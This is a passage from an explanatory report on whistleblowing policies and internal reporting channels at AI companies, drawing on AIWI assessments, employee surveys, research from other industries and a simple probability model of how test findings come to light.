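Google's first place also depends on which companies it is compared with. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a call for developers to publish their policies, cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that put Google among the bottom three. The two rankings used different criteria, but they suggest that the best policies in AI are not especially good by the standards of other industries.

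OpenAI's whistleblowing policy has improved since the institute graded the company. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticised OpenAI for sending reports through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the person reporting. The 2026 policy gives Compliance the central role instead. AIWI found that OpenAI had wholly or partly adopted eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. OpenAI says it was already rewriting the policy when AIWI sent them.

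AIWI also praised the new deadlines, but the policy's text sets them only for the misconduct procedure, so someone who raises only a safety concern is not promised a reply by any date. OpenAI still offers no appeal, and it is unclear how independent Compliance is from the executives it might have to investigate. AIWI adds that the company's promise not to retaliate may give employees no enforceable protection beyond what the law already guarantees.

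The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine developers on governance and accountability. The highest grade was a B, and four developers got an F. Each grade combines four indicators, so it cannot show how much a company's reporting channel had improved.

### What AI employees think of them

A good reporting policy is of little use if staff have never read it or expect trouble for using it. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies and found that a large share did not know about or did not understand their company's reporting system. Some suspected a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said managers automatically learned when someone took the training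 on internal reporting.

AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or surveyed, or break the answers down by company. People who distrust their employer may also be more willing to talk to a whistleblower charity. The answers are good evidence that some AI staff distrust the channels, but they cannot be used to estimate how many do.

There seems to be no published survey of AI employees that gives both a sample size and a measure of trust in reporting channels, though a newer survey may do so. In 2026, AIWI and Coventry University invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer anonymous questions about the concerns they might raise and what stops them from doing so. To keep out impostors, the researchers included questions about small details that only people who work there would know. They do not plan to compare or rank the companies, and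 no results appear to be public yet.

Employees have some reason to be cautious about reporting internally. AIWI cites figures showing that 75% of successful SEC informants in 2021 had raised their concern internally first, and that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had done so. The two percentages describe different groups, but as an illustration, if they described the same group, internal reporters would be about six times as likely as others to suffer retaliation. Part of the gap has an innocent explanation, because an employer can only punish a report it knows about, and the SEC keeps its informants confidential.

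### Who advises insiders

Several outside groups help employees decide whether and how to report. AIWI, founded in 2024 and based in Germany, connects them with lawyers who work for free and offers grants towards legal costs. Its Third Opinion service lets employees anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information.

The evaluator could use Third Opinion to ask whether a biology test is still reliable without a search tool. She would not need to name her company or give either score. A respected biosecurity expert could tell her whether her belief was reasonable before she risked her job over it. But she would have to phrase the question carefully, because a very specific one might reveal how her company tests models. OpenAI's policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct.

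Psst.org, a non-profit for technology workers, runs an encrypted "safe" in which people can deposit a concern. Its lawyers can then look for similar concerns from other people. This would suit an employee who is willing to come forward with colleagues but not alone.

The National Whistleblower Center advises people to generally avoid internal channels, especially if company lawyers handle the reports, because those lawyers must act for the company. AIWI is more open to them, but recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising anything serious. It then suggests judging whether the company can be trusted by asking how it treated people who spoke up before, and whether fixing the problem would help or hurt its commercial plans. The last question is discouraging for the evaluator, since fixing the problem in her case could delay a launch.

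The Information reported that an unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter during AIWI's campaign for published policies.

### Whether reporting makes colleagues more guarded

Joshua Achiam objected to the right-to-warn letter, arguing that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff might disclose what they heard. By the same reasoning, colleagues may write less down, managers may restrict access to test results, leak investigations may make everyone suspicious, and people may fear being recorded. There is some evidence for most of these effects at AI companies, but it mostly concerns lawsuits, espionage and press leaks.

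The clearest case of people writing less comes from Google. In the US government's antitrust case over its search engine, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the company in 2024 for training employees to avoid creating evidence that could hurt it. Staff chats were also deleted after a day unless someone chose to keep them. Google was worried about litigation, not whistleblowers, but the case shows that a company can change what it writes down when it expects outsiders to read it. If the evaluator's managers had ordered the second run in conversation, she could still show from the test logs that someone had switched off the search tool, but she would have trouble proving why.

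OpenAI, by contrast, seems to push employees to keep written records. Some of the researchers it dismissed in October 2026 had used disappearing messages with an outside colleague, and the company objected. Its January policy already treated using unapproved communication channels as misconduct. Korbak described the messages as ordinary security practice, so they are poor evidence that he was afraid of being reported.

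Companies have strong security reasons for restricting access to information. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had limited the number of staff who could see new algorithms and products after accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of copying its models. Anthropic requires two people to approve certain kinds of access to its models. These measures protect what a thief could use to build or copy a model.

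A restriction meant to stop reports, rather than theft, would hide test scores, which are of little use to a thief, from safety staff whom the company already trusts with more valuable secrets. It would probably also follow soon after a complaint. No public case clearly fits this description. Kokotajlo's complaint of a "chilling effect" at OpenAI, which Fortune (2024) reported, was that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over which research on AGI risks the company published. That limits what the public learns, but it does not show that OpenAI hid results from its own researchers.

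The evidence on leak investigations is stronger. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed said the way the company communicated about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, according to the Associated Press. Wang wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why", in a post printed by The Indian Express. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to speaking out. Its research leaders added that they would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, according to the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

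The researchers are parties to the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of their former colleagues. Still, the three simultaneous dismissals, which OpenAI explained only in general terms, may well have made people more cautious about talking to outsiders.

Reporting channels did not necessarily cause the suspicion. OpenAI was already looking for an insider-risk investigator in January 2024, nine months before it published a policy on raising concerns. Futurism noted that a boardroom crisis a few months earlier had produced many leaks. The 2026 investigation began with a press article about a model's design, not with a report to a regulator. A channel that employees trusted might have given some leakers a lawful alternative.

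However, the two systems can overlap. OpenAI's policy lets staff use the Integrity Line to report colleagues for leaking, taking documents home or bypassing access controls. If the evaluator saved a copy of her first score on a personal computer, a colleague could report her through the same line she had hoped to use. The policy makes an exception for taking documents when the law protects it, but she would have to know whether the law protected her copy.

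There is almost no public evidence about the fear of secret recordings. In the nearest case, *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that xAI had asked employees to film their own faces to help train its Grok models, and that some objected. They were worried about what xAI would do with the videos, not about a colleague gathering proof of a hidden danger. In California, recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent is generally a crime, which gives employees some protection. The evaluator should write down what her managers told her instead of recording them.

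### Research from other industries

The largest study of internal reporting is by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020). As AIWI describes it, they analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies that received more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits.

One explanation is that managers hear about problems early enough to fix them. Another is that well-run companies both encourage reports and break fewer laws, in which case adding a hotline to a badly run company would achieve less. Either way, the study is evidence against treating a large number of complaints as a sign of a failing company. But it covers ordinary misconduct such as fraud and harassment, and most of those reports would not have delayed a company's main product.

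Amy Edmondson found a similar pattern in hospitals in the 1990s. She expected the best nursing teams to make the fewest medication errors, but the teams with more supportive managers had higher recorded error rates, most likely because their nurses were more willing to report mistakes. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams whose members felt safe taking risks with one another were more likely to seek feedback, discuss errors and ask for help.

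AI testing also depends on evaluators admitting when a test was badly designed or a score looks wrong. If colleagues stop telling an evaluator about such problems because they fear she will report to the government, the company could lose information that matters more than her report. Edmondson's work supports that worry, but it also suggests that punishing someone for speaking up would do similar damage, because her colleagues would learn to keep quiet.

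Most of the evidence contradicts companies' frequent warning that outside rewards would draw employees away from internal channels. In 2010, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published interviews with 26 people who had helped bring fraud cases against drug companies under a law that could pay them very large sums. Of the 22 who worked inside the companies, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally. The share is similar among SEC informants, at 75%. The SEC supports internal reporting by treating an employee who reports internally, then goes to the SEC within 120 days, as having reported to it on the earlier date.

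In AIWI's case studies of AI and technology whistleblowers, most had first raised their concern internally, and they usually took it outside the company when that failed.

These samples consist mainly of people who eventually reported outside their companies, many of them successfully. Most still used an internal channel first, despite the prospect of a reward, but the samples can't show how many employees would have stayed with that channel if no reward had existed.

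### How many people know about a result

A simple model helps to show what a company gives up when it restricts access to test results. Suppose that n people know of a dangerous finding, and each of them independently reports it with probability q. Each person stays silent with probability 1 − q, so they all stay silent with probability (1 − q)^n. The probability that at least one of them reports it is therefore:

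1 − (1 − q)^n

If ten people know about a finding and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the finding surfaces 40% of the time. If managers cut the group to three, the figure falls to 14%. To get back to 40% with three people, each person's chance of reporting would have to rise to almost 16%, roughly three times the original 5%.

The model makes Achiam's worry more precise. Suppose a new outside channel doubles q to 10%, but managers respond by sharing results with fewer people. If five people still know, the finding surfaces 41% of the time, which is no less often than before. If only three know, it surfaces 27% of the time, and the channel has made concealment easier. The channel does more harm than good only if the number of people with access shrinks by a larger factor than the willingness to report grows.

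But people who work together do not decide independently, and assuming that they do can cause errors in either direction. The table shows the results under different assumptions. In each case, the average chance that a member of the group of ten will report is still 5%.

| Assumption | Ten people know | Three people know |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone decides independently | 40% | 14% |
| The team has either a good culture, where each person reports with a 10% chance, or a bad one, where nobody does; both are equally likely | 33% | 14% |
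| Everyone always makes the same choice | 5% | 5% |
| People in the smaller group are easier to identify, so their chance falls to 3% | 40% | 9% |
| One person has a 50% chance of reporting, and nobody else ever would | 50% | 50% if she is among them, 0% if not |

People on the same team often share a manager, a legal adviser and a view of the company. If they all believe their employer is the most responsible one, as Zarkesh thinks many at Anthropic did, they may all stay silent for the same reason. In that case, the basic model overstates the chance that a finding will surface. It also overstates the value of a large group, because the seventh and eighth people add little if they think like the first six.

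People may also leave reporting to each other. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), students heard what sounded like another student having a seizure over an intercom. Among those who thought they were the only listener, 85% sought help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who thought four others were. If five people each had an independent 31% chance of acting, at least one would act 84% of the time, almost the same as the 85% for a single listener. If AI staff behave this way, restricting access to three people would do less damage than the basic model predicts.

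Anonymity protects an employee less when fewer people know about a finding. An employee who is one of three suspects has more to fear than one of ten, so limiting who knows may make each of them less likely to report.

The example with one determined reporter is probably closest to how such cases happen. Most people stay silent, while a few have unusually strong convictions, savings or another job offer. A manager who wants to keep a result quiet then only has to leave one person off the list of recipients, though this is hard if that person is the evaluator who runs the test. The risk of such exclusions is a good reason for a company to fix in advance who receives every dangerous-capability result. Security staff could still keep the list short, but managers could no longer change it after seeing a bad score.

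The model also does not cover what happens after a report. A regulator is more likely to act if three colleagues back the evaluator's account of the first run, even though her report alone had already revealed the finding.

### Candour and the threat of going outside

OpenAI's research leaders defended the dismissals by writing that they could not do their work "without a high degree of trust". Wang thought AGI could not be safe if the people closest to the risks were afraid to speak. The leaders were describing managers' need to trust staff with secrets, while Wang was describing employees' need to trust that managers will not punish them for bad news. A strict confidentiality rule protects the first kind of trust but can weaken the second.

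Achiam's argument is strongest against disclosure to the press. A product manager who speaks frankly about a flaw may reasonably fear seeing his words in a newspaper without context. He has less to fear if the evaluator sends one test score, in confidence, to an office qualified to interpret it. This worry is therefore a better reason to choose the outside recipient carefully than to rule out outside reporting altogether.

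William Saunders, arguing in support of the right-to-warn letter, took the opposing view that companies take internal complaints more seriously when employees can also report outside the company. If the evaluator can lawfully report to the Attorney General, Compliance has a reason to give her a proper answer first. If she can't, a company that prefers a quick launch loses little by ignoring her. Wiblin, the podcast host, thinks AI companies respond to outside criticism partly because they fear their own staff will decide they work for the bad guys and leave.

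The recent history of the policies gives this argument some support. OpenAI published its first policy after the scandal over its departure agreements. Its longer policy cites SB 53 and came out in the month that law took effect. Anthropic published its policy in December 2025, and AIWI credits it with acting without pressure from regulators. That is only partly right, because SB 53 was about to require an anonymous channel, though not a public policy. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, though Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it became law.

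On the available evidence, a confidential channel to a competent authority seems more likely to strengthen internal reporting than to damage it. Most people still report to their employer first even when they could go elsewhere, and the best-documented loss of trust, at OpenAI, followed dismissals and a leak investigation. This evidence gives less support to a channel that would let staff send confidential test results straight to the press. No study has compared how candid staff at an AI company were before and after an outside channel opened, and better policies do not prove that companies handle reports better.

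The companies could provide much better evidence by publishing how many safety reports they receive, what share are anonymous, how many lead to a change, and how many of the people who made them still work there a year later. If staff came to trust a channel, the anonymous share should fall over time. No major AI company publishes these figures. Anthropic has committed to monitoring how well its policy works, including through external reviews, but has not promised to release the results.
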